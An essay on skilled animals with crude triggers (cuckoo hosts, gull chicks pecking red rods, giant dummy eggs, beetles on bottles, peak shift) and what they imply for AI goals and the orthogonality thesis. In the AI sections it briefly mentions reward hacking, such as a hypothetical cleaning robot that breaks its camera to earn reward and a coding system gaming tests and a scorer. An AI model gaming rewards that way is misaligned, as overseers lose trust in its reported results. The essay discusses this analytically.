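# Skilled Animals with Simple Triggers as Evidence about the Goals of AI Systems

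## Skilled behaviour, simple triggers and the question about AI

The Eurasian reed warbler is a small songbird that nests in the reed beds of northern Europe. Some pairs spend much of the breeding season raising a common cuckoo. The cuckoo is a brood parasite, an animal that leaves its young for another species, the host, to raise. A female cuckoo lays her egg in the warblers' nest while they are away. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' own eggs or young out of the nest, and the warblers go on catching insects all day for the cuckoo. Fromme (2018), in *This Baby Bird Is a Mother’s Nightmare*, reports that the chick grows from 0.1 to 3.2 ounces (about 90 grams) within 30 days, reaching nearly eight times the weight of the adult that feeds it. Feeding it takes as much work as feeding a normal brood. van Oosten (2023), in *Food Provisioning and Body Mass of Nestling Meadow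 Pipits and Cuckoos*, filmed another host, the meadow pipit, and counted about as many feeds for a single cuckoo over 22 days as for a whole brood of pipits over 13.

Reed warblers are skilled animals. According to a University of Cambridge profile of the zoologist Nick Davies, who has studied them for more than 30 years, they migrate some 5,000 km between Britain and West Africa, hang their nests from reeds, keep their chicks warm, and watch for danger while they hunt. When there is a cuckoo chick in the nest, they use these skills to raise it.

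Does skill in pursuing a target show how refined the target is? This matters for artificial intelligence because some writers take animals like the warbler as evidence that a very capable AI system could pursue a crude target that its makers never intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument from what natural selection produced in humans. Whether the animals support that conclusion depends on exactly what has gone wrong in the warblers' nest, and everyday words like "goal" and "purpose" are too imprecise to describe it.

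### Criterion, end, trigger and means

The selection criterion is whatever is favoured by the process that shapes an agent. For the warbler, that process is natural selection and the criterion is reproductive success. Feeding a cuckoo does nothing for the warbler's reproductive success. According to the theory described in *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, natural selection penalises animals that give costly care to non-relatives, so parents should have evolved ways to recognise their kin.

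An agent's end, or final goal, is what it pursues for its own sake. Nobody can tell the warbler's end from its feeding trips, because several explanations predict the same flights to and from the reeds. The bird may be trying to raise its own young and mistaking the cuckoo for one of them. It may be trying to fill any open mouth in its nest, or to stop the noise of begging. Or it may have no end in this sense, only a chain of responses, each of which sets off the next.

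A trigger is a feature, or a small set of features, that sets off or steers a behaviour. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, call it a releaser or sign stimulus. In the warblers' nest, the open mouth and the begging call are triggers, and the cuckoo chick's call is a very effective one. Davies told The Naked Scientists' *Planet Earth* that the chick begs so fast that it sounds like a whole brood of hungry host chicks.

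The means are what the agent does to reach its end, such as the warbler's hunting, nest-building and guarding. They are more sophisticated the more the agent plans, learns and works around obstacles. Some of the warbler's means are fairly sophisticated. Reed warblers sometimes throw a suspicious egg out of the nest, but according to the University of Cambridge profile, they do this only when signs of danger at their own nest agree with signals from neighbouring birds.

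People often confuse these four. Someone who knows that natural selection rewards reproduction may conclude that the warbler wants to reproduce, which mistakes the criterion for the end. Someone who learns that a recorded call makes the bird bring more food may conclude that the bird wants to quiet the call, which mistakes the trigger for the end. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) draws part of this distinction for AI. It separates the "base objective" of a training process from the "mesa-objective" that a trained system itself pursues, and uses evolution and the human brain to illustrate the gap, though a footnote warns that the evolutionary analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the familiar example of people who act on pleasure, love and curiosity, which once went along with leaving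 more offspring, but who now use contraception.

The gap can exist because selection works on behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding system whose reward depends on the tests its code passes and on a score from a second model. A system that wants reward for its own sake would earn the maximum reward, and so would one with several small motives, such as passing tests where there are tests and pleasing the scorer where there is a scorer. An observer could not tell the two apart from the reward record alone.

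### Narrow, crude and exploitable

"Crude goal" can also refer to three different faults. An end is narrow when it concerns only a few things. A detector, the part of an agent that recognises things, is crude when it relies on only a few features. A behaviour is exploitable when someone who controls its triggers can turn it against the function it evolved or was built to serve. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone.

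An AI can have a narrow goal without being easy to fool. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. Such a machine could check every digit by two independent methods, so a rival who gave it false digits would not deceive it.

A bird that begins its migration when the days shorten to a certain length has a crude detector, because the detector responds to only one feature. Nobody can change the length of the day outside an aviary, so nobody can exploit the detector there. The timing of the migration is also no evidence of how many things matter to the bird.

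People are often exploited without having the other two faults. A museum curator may care about many things and examine a painting's canvas, pigment, brushwork and papers, yet still buy a forgery because the forger got all of them right.

Behaviour can also fail to serve its function when no other animal is exploiting it. The study *Mine or my neighbours’ offspring* swapped chicks between the nests of little auks, a seabird that breeds in colonies, and the parents fed the unfamiliar chicks about as often as they had fed their own. On that measure the little auk's detector looks as crude as the warbler's, but the error appeared only when people moved the chicks. *Adoption and feeding of fieldfare nestlings and fledglings by European blackbird* describes a case from June 2022, with no parasite involved, in which a male blackbird fed a brood of fieldfares, a related thrush, for about two weeks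 and twice chased the fieldfare parents away. Observers never saw him feed his own chicks, which his mate raised alone.

The warbler plainly shows exploitability, and its failure to reject such an odd chick suggests a crude detector. Whether it also has a narrow goal is still open, and this question matters most for the argument about AI. If the warbler wants its own young to thrive but cannot tell them from a cuckoo, it would stop feeding the cuckoo if it had better eyes and ears. If it wants to fill open mouths, sharper senses would only help it find more of them.

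### How natural selection and AI training work

Natural selection needs variation, retention and differences in fitness (Hendrycks, 2024, *Introduction to ML Safety*). Individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and variants that leave more offspring make up a larger share of the next generation. Suppose that some warblers respond a little faster than others to begging, that the tendency is heritable, and that faster feeders raise more young. After many generations, most warblers will feed fast. No step requires a bird to know why fast feeding helps, or puts a goal in its head. Selection spreads whatever inherited machinery happened to produce the successful behaviour in the conditions of the time.

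Most current AI systems are neural networks: very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a loss, a number J that is high when the network performs badly, and reduce it by gradient descent. For each parameter θ, a computer works out how J would change if θ rose slightly, and then makes a small change in the direction that lowers J:

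θ(new) = θ(old) − ε × ∂J/∂θ

Here ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Hanada compares the procedure to finding low ground in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball reaches a low point, though perhaps not the lowest, and that point might correspond to a bad rule. For example, if several of the dogs in the training photographs are huskies standing in snow, the parameters can settle on "snow means dog". Computing each step from a small random batch of examples makes this less likely, because the rule doesn't help in batches without those photographs.

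Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed. A probability of 0.5 for the right word gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. Training makes small adjustments to the network to reduce this loss, and over enormous amounts of text these teach it far more than word order. For example, some web pages contain sentences followed by their translations, and a network that can translate will predict those pages better. The resulting system continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, which is one reason developers train it further.

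Reward training is a later stage that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on some measure. In one common version, people choose the better of two responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and gradient descent raises the probability of each response in proportion to its score. In other versions, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The measure can be wrong, as in a hypothetical case Hanada retells, where a cleaning robot earns reward whenever it detects no trash and learns to break its own camera. The *AI Safety Report 2026* from heise online, which summarises an international scientific assessment, reports that gains in capability come increasingly from refinement after pretraining, called "post-training".

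### The orthogonality thesis

Much of this debate draws on the philosophical claim in Bostrom's 2012 paper that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that, with some exceptions, an agent at any level of intelligence could in principle have any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. An agent that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could therefore be as intelligent as one that cures diseases, because an intelligent search for good plans can serve either goal.

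Two of Bostrom's qualifications to his thesis bear on animals. First, a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, since these would take up memory and processing power. This is a reason to expect simple minds to have simple goals, but it doesn't imply that more complex minds will have complex ones. Second, Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. For the same reason, the thesis provides no estimate of how often intelligence and crude goals will occur together.

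Animals could help with that, and they are a wider sample than philosophers usually draw on. A later defence of the thesis, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, begins with very able scientists who did terrible things, among them Ted Kaczynski and Shirō Ishii. But they all had human brains, and Bostrom himself regards human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Adding birds, fish and insects widens the sample a good deal, though it still contains only evolved creatures. Bostrom expects such creatures to have motives related to food, injury, reproduction and the like, and an artificial mind need not have any of these.

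### Three claims that animals might support

The weakest claim is that an agent could pursue a crude end with great skill. One good case would establish it. The case would need evidence that the animal's means are flexible, not a fixed routine, and evidence about the end itself. Showing that a simple object triggers the behaviour is not enough, because a bird that mistakes the object for something else and a bird with a narrow end may both respond to it. Bostrom defends the possibility by argument alone. A real animal would also show that great skill and a crude end can arise together and survive.

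A stronger claim, about frequency, is that skilled pursuit of crude ends is common when a blind process shapes agents. Striking cases cannot support this claim, however many there are, because biologists look for misfires and write up the ones they find. To get the right evidence, a researcher might draw a hundred behaviours from many species without knowing in advance which ones misfire, test each with altered stimuli, and count how many serve crude ends. The count would have to include animals that are hard to fool, such as the Australian hosts that, according to the University of Cambridge profile, reject chicks unlike their own.

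*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives two theoretical reasons to expect selection to produce proxies, meaning things that accompanied the selection criterion in past conditions but may not in new ones. First, an agent that represents "passing on my genes" and aims at it is harder to evolve than one that cares about bodily damage, sex, power and knowledge. Second, proxies give faster feedback than the true objective. But a creature that cares about all four things does not have a narrow goal, so these are reasons to expect proxies, though not crude ones. Applying the frequency claim to AI would also require showing that training resembles natural selection in the respects that produced the proxies.

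The persistence claim, that ends stay crude as capability grows, would worry AI developers most. Crude ends in simple animals are not evidence for or against it. Testing it requires comparing species, or stages of an individual's life, with flexibility and the crudeness of ends measured separately, to see whether crudeness falls as flexibility rises. The comparison must also distinguish ends from detectors, since a cleverer animal may recognise more impostors while wanting the same thing as a duller one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allows that starting with cognitively sophisticated agents might make it easier to evolve one that aims at the criterion directly. If more flexible animals proved to have richer ends, the persistence claim would lose most of its support from animals, but Bostrom's thesis would be unaffected because it concerns only what is possible.

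## What supernormal stimulus experiments found

A cuckoo chick differs from a young reed warbler in size, colour, voice and behaviour, so watching a warbler feed one does not show which feature the warbler responds to. Ethologists have learned more from models, because they can change one feature at a time and count the animal's responses. Some models were supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated or artificial objects that draw a stronger response than the natural object. Showing that a model is supernormal requires a fair comparison with the natural object, or at least with a good copy of it, and some well-known cases lack that comparison.

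### Herring gull chicks and the red patch

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Its chicks peck at the patch soon after hatching, and the parent brings up half-digested food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his students studied what makes the chicks peck by holding cardboard gull heads in front of them and counting the pecks. In the earliest experiment, the heads had yellow bills with patches that varied in colour and position.

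The caption to Macmillan's textbook figure *Expression of a Fixed Action Pattern* gives a simple version of the results. Chicks peck at a cardboard head with a red dot, and even at a bill with a red dot and no head, but respond only a little to a head without the dot.

According to *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009), the figures that Tinbergen published in 1948 showed more pecks at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the data. His reasoning was sound, since chicks lose interest in a model that they keep seeing. If a chick pecks ten times when it first sees any model and one time fewer at each later viewing, a model that it sees once will average 10 pecks and a model that it sees four times will average 8.5, even though the chick likes both equally.

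But Tinbergen later described an experiment he had never done, in which every model appeared equally often. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen left data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. She also recalls that ten Cate found discrepancies between the sheets and the published figures. In an essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's accounts moved further from the data over the years, until they differed on when and how he did the experiment and on its outcome. Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009) points out that textbooks then repeated the cleaner story.

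Ten Cate and colleagues ran both experiments with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it did not come first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, the red-patched model came first and the others kept the same order as before. Tinbergen was therefore right about the chicks' preference, but the best evidence for it is the 2009 data.

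A red patch and a green one may differ in brightness as well as hue, which could also have misled him. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* (1970), Delius and Thompson let chicks walk towards one of two lit panels. At four different intensities, the chicks chose red over green in 69 to 81 per cent of trials. Their choice of green varied erratically with intensity, from 31 per cent of trials to 6 per cent at the next step down and back to 31 per cent at the step below that. The preference for red is evidently robust, and it appears in walking as well as pecking. Testing another colour at only one intensity could give a misleading result for that colour.

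### Retesting the red rod

The correction concerned the colour of the patch. A more striking result, published by Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck in 1950, was that an artificial object can draw more pecks than a gull's head. They found that chicks pecked more at a long, narrow bill than at a normal one, and most of all at a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. The rod looks very little like a gull. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) reports that Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the result statistically.

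Ross-Smith repeated the comparison with a close relative, the lesser black-backed gull, on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. The 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator, were about a day old on average, and had never seen a parent. Each chick saw three models in random order for 30 seconds each. The chicks pecked an average of 21.7 times at a striped rod 3 mm thick, 17.1 times at a flat card model of an adult's head in profile, and 16.2 times at a card model of the head from below. The lower count for the head from below is evidence against Tinbergen and Perdeck's suggestion that chicks peck at the rod because it resembles the parent's bill from below.

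Two further experiments, with 22 chicks each, set the rod and the card head among hybrid models that had some of the rod's features. The rod's advantage varied a great deal:

| Other models in the test | Pecks at card head (30 s) | Pecks at rod (30 s) | Rod's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head from below | 17.1 | 21.7 | 27% |
| Heads with one rod feature | 10.4 | 20.9 | 101% |
| Heads with three rod features | 20.1 | 22.0 | 9% (not significant) |

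The rod drew about the same response each time, but the response to the ordinary head nearly doubled when most of the other models were highly attractive. Ross-Smith suggests that the attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking. If so, a single figure for the rod's advantage over the head means little unless we know which other models the chicks saw.

The hybrids also show which features drew the most pecks. Adding three white stripes to the card head drew 6.7 more pecks. Making the bill red drew 3.5 more, though with so few chicks this could have been chance. Doubling the bill's length drew 0.6 more, and thinning it drew 0.1 more. These increases add up to 10.9 pecks, and the whole rod drew 10.5 more than the head, so the chicks seem to respond to a sum of separate features more than to an overall likeness. When Ross-Smith removed features instead, removing the stripes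 reduced pecking the most, followed by removing the red.

The strong effect of stripes is odd, since no gull in this group has white stripes on its bill. Ten chicks given a choice between a plain red strip of card and a red strip with three stripes 3 mm wide averaged 1.4 pecks at the plain strip and 16.3 at the striped one. Ross-Smith suspects that the stripes resemble the segments of worms. If so, the chicks may take the rod for food rather than for an exceptionally good parent.

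More exaggeration did not always bring more pecks. Rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick drew the most, about 18.6 in 30 seconds, compared with 13.3 for a 1 mm rod and 15.7 for a 12 mm one. A strip covered with stripes did not consistently draw more pecks than a strip with three.

Experience also changes what chicks peck at. Ross-Smith found that among chicks that had spent time with their parents, the heavier ones, which were probably older, pecked less at flat models and more at solid models and real heads. The evidence for the crude trigger is therefore strongest for the first day or two of life, before a chick has had much chance to learn what a parent looks like.

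### Laughing gulls and domestic chicks

The thin bill was less effective with laughing gulls, an American species whose adults have no red spot. In June 1959, Hailman tested chicks from a North Carolina colony with three sets of five cardboard models (*Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, 1962). The models appeared in random order, for a minute each.

In the set that varied the head, a standard laughing gull model averaged 19.2 pecks. A bill without a head averaged 7.1, and a head without a bill averaged 1.1. A misshapen head, which Hailman patterned on a cock's, averaged 14.2, not significantly fewer than the standard model. The bill was the most important part, but the head mattered too. Tinbergen and Perdeck, by contrast, had found that herring gull chicks pecked just as much at a bill without a head.

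In the set that varied the bill, the standard bill and a more pointed one each averaged about 27 pecks, a very long, thin bill averaged 20.7, and short and rounded bills averaged about 10. The long bill was not supernormal here, since it did no better than the standard one and perhaps worse. Detailed models of other species also drew few pecks, with 5.9 for a herring gull's head and 4.3 for a ring-billed gull's, compared with 23.3 for a detailed laughing gull model.

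These chicks were harder to fool than Tinbergen's, but the species may not be the reason. Hailman took them from their nests at ages from newly hatched to nearly ready to fly, so many had already fed from a real laughing gull's bill. Each set had only nine or ten chicks, and Hailman calls the differences between species tentative because the researchers had used different methods and chicks of different ages. According to Ross-Smith, Hailman's later work did find supernormal pecking in laughing gulls.

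A trigger can affect behavior without being exaggerated. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill* varied the spot on a dummy head only within the range found in wild gulls, and still found a strong effect on how intensely chicks begged. Ross-Smith found a weaker effect at the top of the range, where medium and large spots drew equal numbers of pecks, though small spots drew fewer.

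An experiment on domestic chickens shows how the effect of one feature can depend on another. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and tested them within 14 hours. Each chick stood between two screens, one showing a large square about 11 cm across and the other showing five small squares with the same total area.

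When all the squares were red, 35 chicks went first to the large one and 11 to the small ones. When all were yellow, 16 went to the large square, 24 went to the small ones, and another 22 never left the middle. The difference between 16 and 24 could be due to chance. In two further tests, the large square differed from the small ones in colour as well as size. Chicks strongly preferred one large red square to five small yellow ones, but when the large square was yellow and the small ones red, they spent only about 28 per cent of their choosing time near the large square. Colour therefore mattered more than size, and size had a clear effect only when the squares were all red.

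Freeland and colleagues chose redness and large size because both are features of a hen. In photographs of wild junglefowl, the hens' heads were redder and darker than the chicks'. The experiment shows that a bird with no visual experience will approach a shape on a screen because of two simple features. The squares are not supernormal stimuli in the strict sense, since no chick had to choose between a square and a hen.

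### Giant eggs

If an egg lies just outside a herring gull's nest, the gull reaches over it with its bill and rolls it back in. Experimenters can therefore test a gull's preferences by offering it two dummy eggs and seeing which one it fetches. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, and his colleague R. H. Drent built a research programme on such tests at the University of Groningen. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, counts twelve breeding seasons of work between 1951 and 1974.

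The group used dummies from half to twice the length and width of a normal egg, so the largest had eight times the volume. The gulls were more likely to retrieve bigger dummies. They also had a second, weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest dummies. Green was the most effective background colour, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. More speckles, smaller speckles and a stronger contrast between speckles and background also made retrieval more likely. The gulls preferred egg-shaped dummies, but they also rolled in cylinders and prisms and sat on them.

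As with the red rod, the effects of the features added together. One dummy egg was green, densely covered in dark speckles and normally proportioned, but 50% larger than a real egg. The birds clearly preferred it to real eggs. This is much better evidence for a supernormal stimulus than a single odd choice, because the researchers could relate the result to size, colour and speckling separately.

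The gulls also responded to other features. Standard dummies that the researchers meant as copies of natural eggs were less effective than real eggs, so the copies must have lacked something. The least attractive colours could make the gulls stop incubating. Gulls also tended to learn a preference for a peculiar dummy they had sat on, unless it went against one of their strong original preferences.

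Popular accounts leave much of this out. *Baerends' eggs*, a museum story from the University of Groningen, describes about 200 fake eggs and a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. It reports that gulls care about an egg's size and shape, but not its colour, and little about its dots. The Baerends group's own measurements contradict it on both colour and dots.

The oystercatcher, a black and white shorebird, is more famous than the gulls for choosing an artificial egg far too large for it. The usual source is Tinbergen's 1951 book *The Study of Instinct*, the only work Ross-Smith cites for this behaviour. A picture of a bird astride a giant egg is good evidence that an oystercatcher will make such a choice, but it doesn't show how often oystercatchers do so, how the preference changes with size, or whether colour matters. Those questions have been better studied in the herring gull.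 The oystercatcher evidence mainly suggests that the effect is not limited to gulls.

### Beetles on beer bottles

In the best-known case from outside the laboratory, male jewel beetles tried to mate with beer bottles. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz discovered this by chance in Western Australia in the early 1980s, when they noticed large beetles flying low and landing on the ground. Rentz recalls in Bunyipco's *Beetles on bottle* (2011) that the beetles were landing on "stubbies", small beer bottles that people had thrown away.

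Gwynne and Rentz then ran a small field test, published in 1983. They set four stubbies side by side on open ground where passing males could see them. According to the results quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and the researchers saw six males in total mount the bottles. The males stayed until someone removed them, and one stayed while ants bit his genitals.

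Rentz attributes the attraction to the bottle's colour and the small bumps near its base, which resemble features of a female. According to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, females are also larger than males and cannot fly, so a flying male is searching for something big on the ground. The explanation is plausible, but a test with four bottles cannot separate the effect of colour from that of the bumps. Some later sightings suggest that colour may be enough. Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, reports males of the same kind trying to mate with fluorescent safety equipment.

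The four-bottle test shows that males mistake bottles for mates and do not correct the mistake. Rentz calls the bottles "super females", but the test did not include a real female, so it does not show whether males would choose a bottle over one. Better evidence of a supernormal response in insects comes from the silver-washed fritillary, a butterfly. Males react to the flashing pattern of a female's moving wings, and Ross-Smith cites work from the 1950s in which artificially speeding up the flashing excited them more.

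### How much skill these cases involve

Most of the behaviour in these experiments is simple. A chick's peck is a single aimed movement, and the Macmillan textbook caption classes it as a fixed action pattern, an inborn movement that takes much the same form each time. Rolling an egg back into the nest takes longer but is almost as stereotyped. A male jewel beetle does somewhat more. He searches from the air, picks out an object, lands and mounts it, but nobody reported a beetle getting around an obstacle to reach a bottle.

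"Fixed" is too strong a word for the chicks' behaviour, because they do learn. They lose interest in things they have seen repeatedly, and they come to know their parents. This learning makes them better at recognising a parent but does not give them cleverer ways to reach a painted rod.

These experiments are therefore good evidence that animals respond to crude triggers, but not that they use sophisticated means. A thermostat also responds to a single feature, without being a skilled agent with a crude goal. The weakest of the three claims about animals requires a case in which an agent pursues a crude end with great skill, and these experiments cannot provide one.

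This is easy to miss because the animals can be very capable. Ross-Smith describes adult gulls that follow ploughs to catch worms, stamp on grass to bring worms to the surface, and steal food from other birds. Some use bread that people throw to them as bait for ornamental fish. But gulls show this flexibility in foraging, whereas the crude trigger that leads them to roll an oversized green dummy into the nest belongs to a separate behaviour. The argument about AI needs flexibility and a crude trigger in the same pursuit. One way to test for this would be to put the giant egg where a gull could not simply roll it into the nest, and see whether the bird worked out another way to get it.

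## Why exaggerated signals work on animals and artificial networks

No herring gull lays an egg 50% larger than normal, and none has a bill like a red rod with white rings. Natural selection could not shape how gulls respond to such objects, because gulls never met them. Their response depends on how a rule that worked for ordinary eggs and bills happens to extend to these objects. Several simple rules give a stronger response outside the natural range than anywhere inside it. The same thing happens in artificial neural networks, where researchers can examine the rule itself.

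### Adding up separate cues

Herring gulls add up an egg's size, colour and speckling, which is an example of cue summation. Suppose each feature can contribute up to 10 points, and real eggs get between 4 and 7 for each. An ordinary egg might total 16 and the best possible real egg 21, but a dummy with the ideal size, colour and speckling would total 30. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* makes the general point that an object combining several key stimuli can have a stronger effect than almost any natural object. The animal treats such an object as a very clear example of a kind, even though the object may not belong to that kind.

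Summation explains how a dummy can draw a stronger response than the real object by combining features. But a gull also responds more strongly to an egg larger than any gull lays, and summation doesn't explain why. That depends on how the response changes as a single feature, in this case size, varies.

### Peak shift

Psychologists have studied this question by training animals to tell two stimuli apart. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (Ghirlanda and Enquist) describes a 1959 experiment in which Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to a light of 550 nanometres but not to a light of another wavelength. When Hanson then tested a range of wavelengths, the birds responded most to one slightly beyond 550 nanometres, on the side away from the unrewarded light. This effect is called peak shift, and it was larger when the two training lights were closer together.

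The shift depends on having to avoid something similar to the rewarded signal. In another experiment, pigeons got a reward for responding to a tone of 1,000 hertz but not to silence. Silence is no closer to a high tone than to a low one, and the birds still responded most at about 1,000 hertz.

The traditional explanation treats an animal's response as the difference between two bell-shaped curves. One is the tendency to respond, which peaks at the rewarded stimulus, and the other is the tendency to hold back, which peaks at the unrewarded one. The difference is greatest a little beyond the rewarded stimulus. But when the stimuli differ in intensity, animals' responses often keep rising, which subtracting bell curves cannot produce.

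Ghirlanda and Enquist start instead from the cells in a sense organ. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each cell. To find the "overlap" of two stimuli, they multiply the activations cell by cell and add the products. The predicted response to a new stimulus s then depends on

d(s) = overlap of s with the rewarded stimulus − overlap of s with the unrewarded stimulus

The ringed plover, a small shorebird, lays light brown eggs with dark brown speckles on brownish-grey sand or gravel. In a 1937 experiment, plovers preferred white dummy eggs with black speckles. In a simplified model, the plover's eye has only two cells, one pointed at the egg's background colour and one at a speckle. The bare nest activates both cells at 0.5, a real egg activates them at 0.7 and 0.3, and the black-and-white dummy activates them at 1 and 0. With the egg as the positive stimulus and the nest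 as the negative one, the nest scores 0, the egg 0.08 and the dummy 0.20. The dummy scores highest because it differs from the nest in the same way as the egg does, but more strongly. Ghirlanda and Enquist call this explanation provisional because the 1937 experimenters tried no other dummies.

The model also gives a reason why some responses peak and others keep rising. A louder noise drives the same cells harder, so the score keeps rising. A change in wavelength or pitch excites different cells, and far enough from the rewarded stimulus, these no longer overlap with the cells that stimulus excites. Results from rats trained to distinguish noises of 78 and 87 decibels fit the prediction. Rats rewarded for the louder noise responded more as the noise grew louder, and rats rewarded for the quieter one responded more as it grew quieter.

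In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence of these patterns in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found much the same shapes for learned and inherited responses. They saw no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, which is a good reason to apply the laboratory results to how gulls respond to eggs. But a response that seems to keep rising has only been shown to rise as far as the most extreme stimulus tested. Pigeons trained on light intensity showed a clear peak when the test range was wide enough.

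The effect can also be slight. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees chose a new stimulus just beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, peak shift emerges when conditions make it harder to use a rule, which suggests that it comes more from comparing appearances than from reasoning about them.

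### An example with egg sizes

A little probability shows when an exaggerated object should win. Suppose that a bird's own eggs average 50 mm in length and that other objects near the nest average 40 mm. Both vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mm, so about two-thirds of each lie within 5 mm of their average. The bird has only length to go on. The most informative score it could use is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how common a length x is among its own eggs divided by how common it is among other objects:

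score = [(x − 40)² − (x − 50)²] / 50 = 0.4(x − 45)

The score rises in a straight line with length and has no upper limit. An average egg of 50 mm scores 2, and a 70 mm dummy scores 10. Only about one in 30,000 of the bird's own eggs would be that long, but the dummy scores higher because that length is even rarer among other objects. A length of 70 mm is four standard deviations above the average for the bird's eggs and six above the average for everything else.

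Now let the other objects vary more, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and leave the eggs as they were:

score = ln 2 + (x − 40)²/200 − (x − 50)²/50

| Length of object | Score when other objects vary by 5 mm | Score when other objects vary by 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| 50 mm | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 53 mm | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 mm | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 70 mm | 10.0 | −2.8 |

The score now peaks near 53 mm, slightly above the average egg, and falls below zero at about 63 mm. The 70 mm dummy is about 17 times more likely to be one of the other objects than an egg. The eggs are the same, but the bird's surroundings now include enough large objects that a very long one is probably not an egg. Extreme exaggeration works on a bird that judges this way only if few of the non-egg objects in its past were on the exaggerated side of the range.

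To act on a score, an animal also needs a threshold. Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, models predators that must tell good prey from bad, using two bell curves that are two standard deviations apart, as in the first egg example. The predator attacks everything on one side of a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how common each kind of prey is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. With Lynn's values for gains and losses, a bird in the first example should accept anything over about 48 mm if other objects are three times as common as eggs, and anything over about 42 mm if eggs are three times as common. A 70 mm dummy is far above both thresholds, so more caution about ordinary mistakes doesn't protect the bird from an extreme one. A separate check on whether the object resembles any egg the bird has ever had would help.

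Real animals may or may not compute anything like this. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007) found that chicks extend what they have learned to new colours in a way that is consistent with Bayesian inference, the branch of probability used to derive the egg score. Experience quickly changed how far the chicks generalised, and the egg example likewise depends on how varied the bird's past has been.

Exaggerating a signal in an arbitrary direction should not strengthen the response to it, and an experiment with wild birds is consistent with that. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) trained tits to look for mealworms in dishes with a printed fly on the lid and to leave dishes with a printed wasp, which were empty. They then added printed insects that were intermediate between two wasp species, and others that exaggerated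 the differences between the two. The more an insect differed from the nearest real wasp, the less the birds avoided it, even when it was one of the exaggerated ones. However, this is a weak test of peak shift, because the insects exaggerated how the wasps differ from each other rather than how they differ from the fly, and because their dishes contained food, so the birds could learn to open them.

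### Weak selection against extreme responses

An open-ended preference harms an animal only when the animal encounters an extreme object. If one gull in 10,000 found a giant egg-shaped stone and lost a whole brood by sitting on it, the average loss per gull would be 0.01 per cent of a brood. Even a small benefit from preferring slightly larger eggs would outweigh that.

*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* examines a cichlid fish that lives in empty snail shells. The researchers printed replica shells with features up to three standard deviations above the average. The most common pattern was an open-ended preference, strongest for the most exaggerated shells. To explain supernormal preferences, the researchers suggest that the fish rarely get the chance to act on this preference in the wild, where few shells are so extreme. The replicas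 were still plausible shells, and the researchers say that a proper test of supernormal preferences would need more exaggerated ones.

The snails that made the shells are dead and gain nothing from being chosen, but a living signaller can gain a great deal. *Endless forms of sexual selection* describes how a bias in the animal that receives a signal can favour ever more extreme forms of it, such as longer tails in male birds.

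### Enquist and Arak's simulations

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and A. Arak used small artificial neural networks to study whether such biases arise simply from learning to recognise something. India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes their study. The network's input represented a male bird with a tail of a certain length, and its output represented the strength of a female's response. A procedure modelled on natural selection adjusted the network until it recognised the right males. The network then responded more strongly to some forms it had never seen than to those it had evolved to recognise. Training had determined its response to familiar males but not its response to longer tails. Enquist and Arak called such tendencies "hidden preferences".

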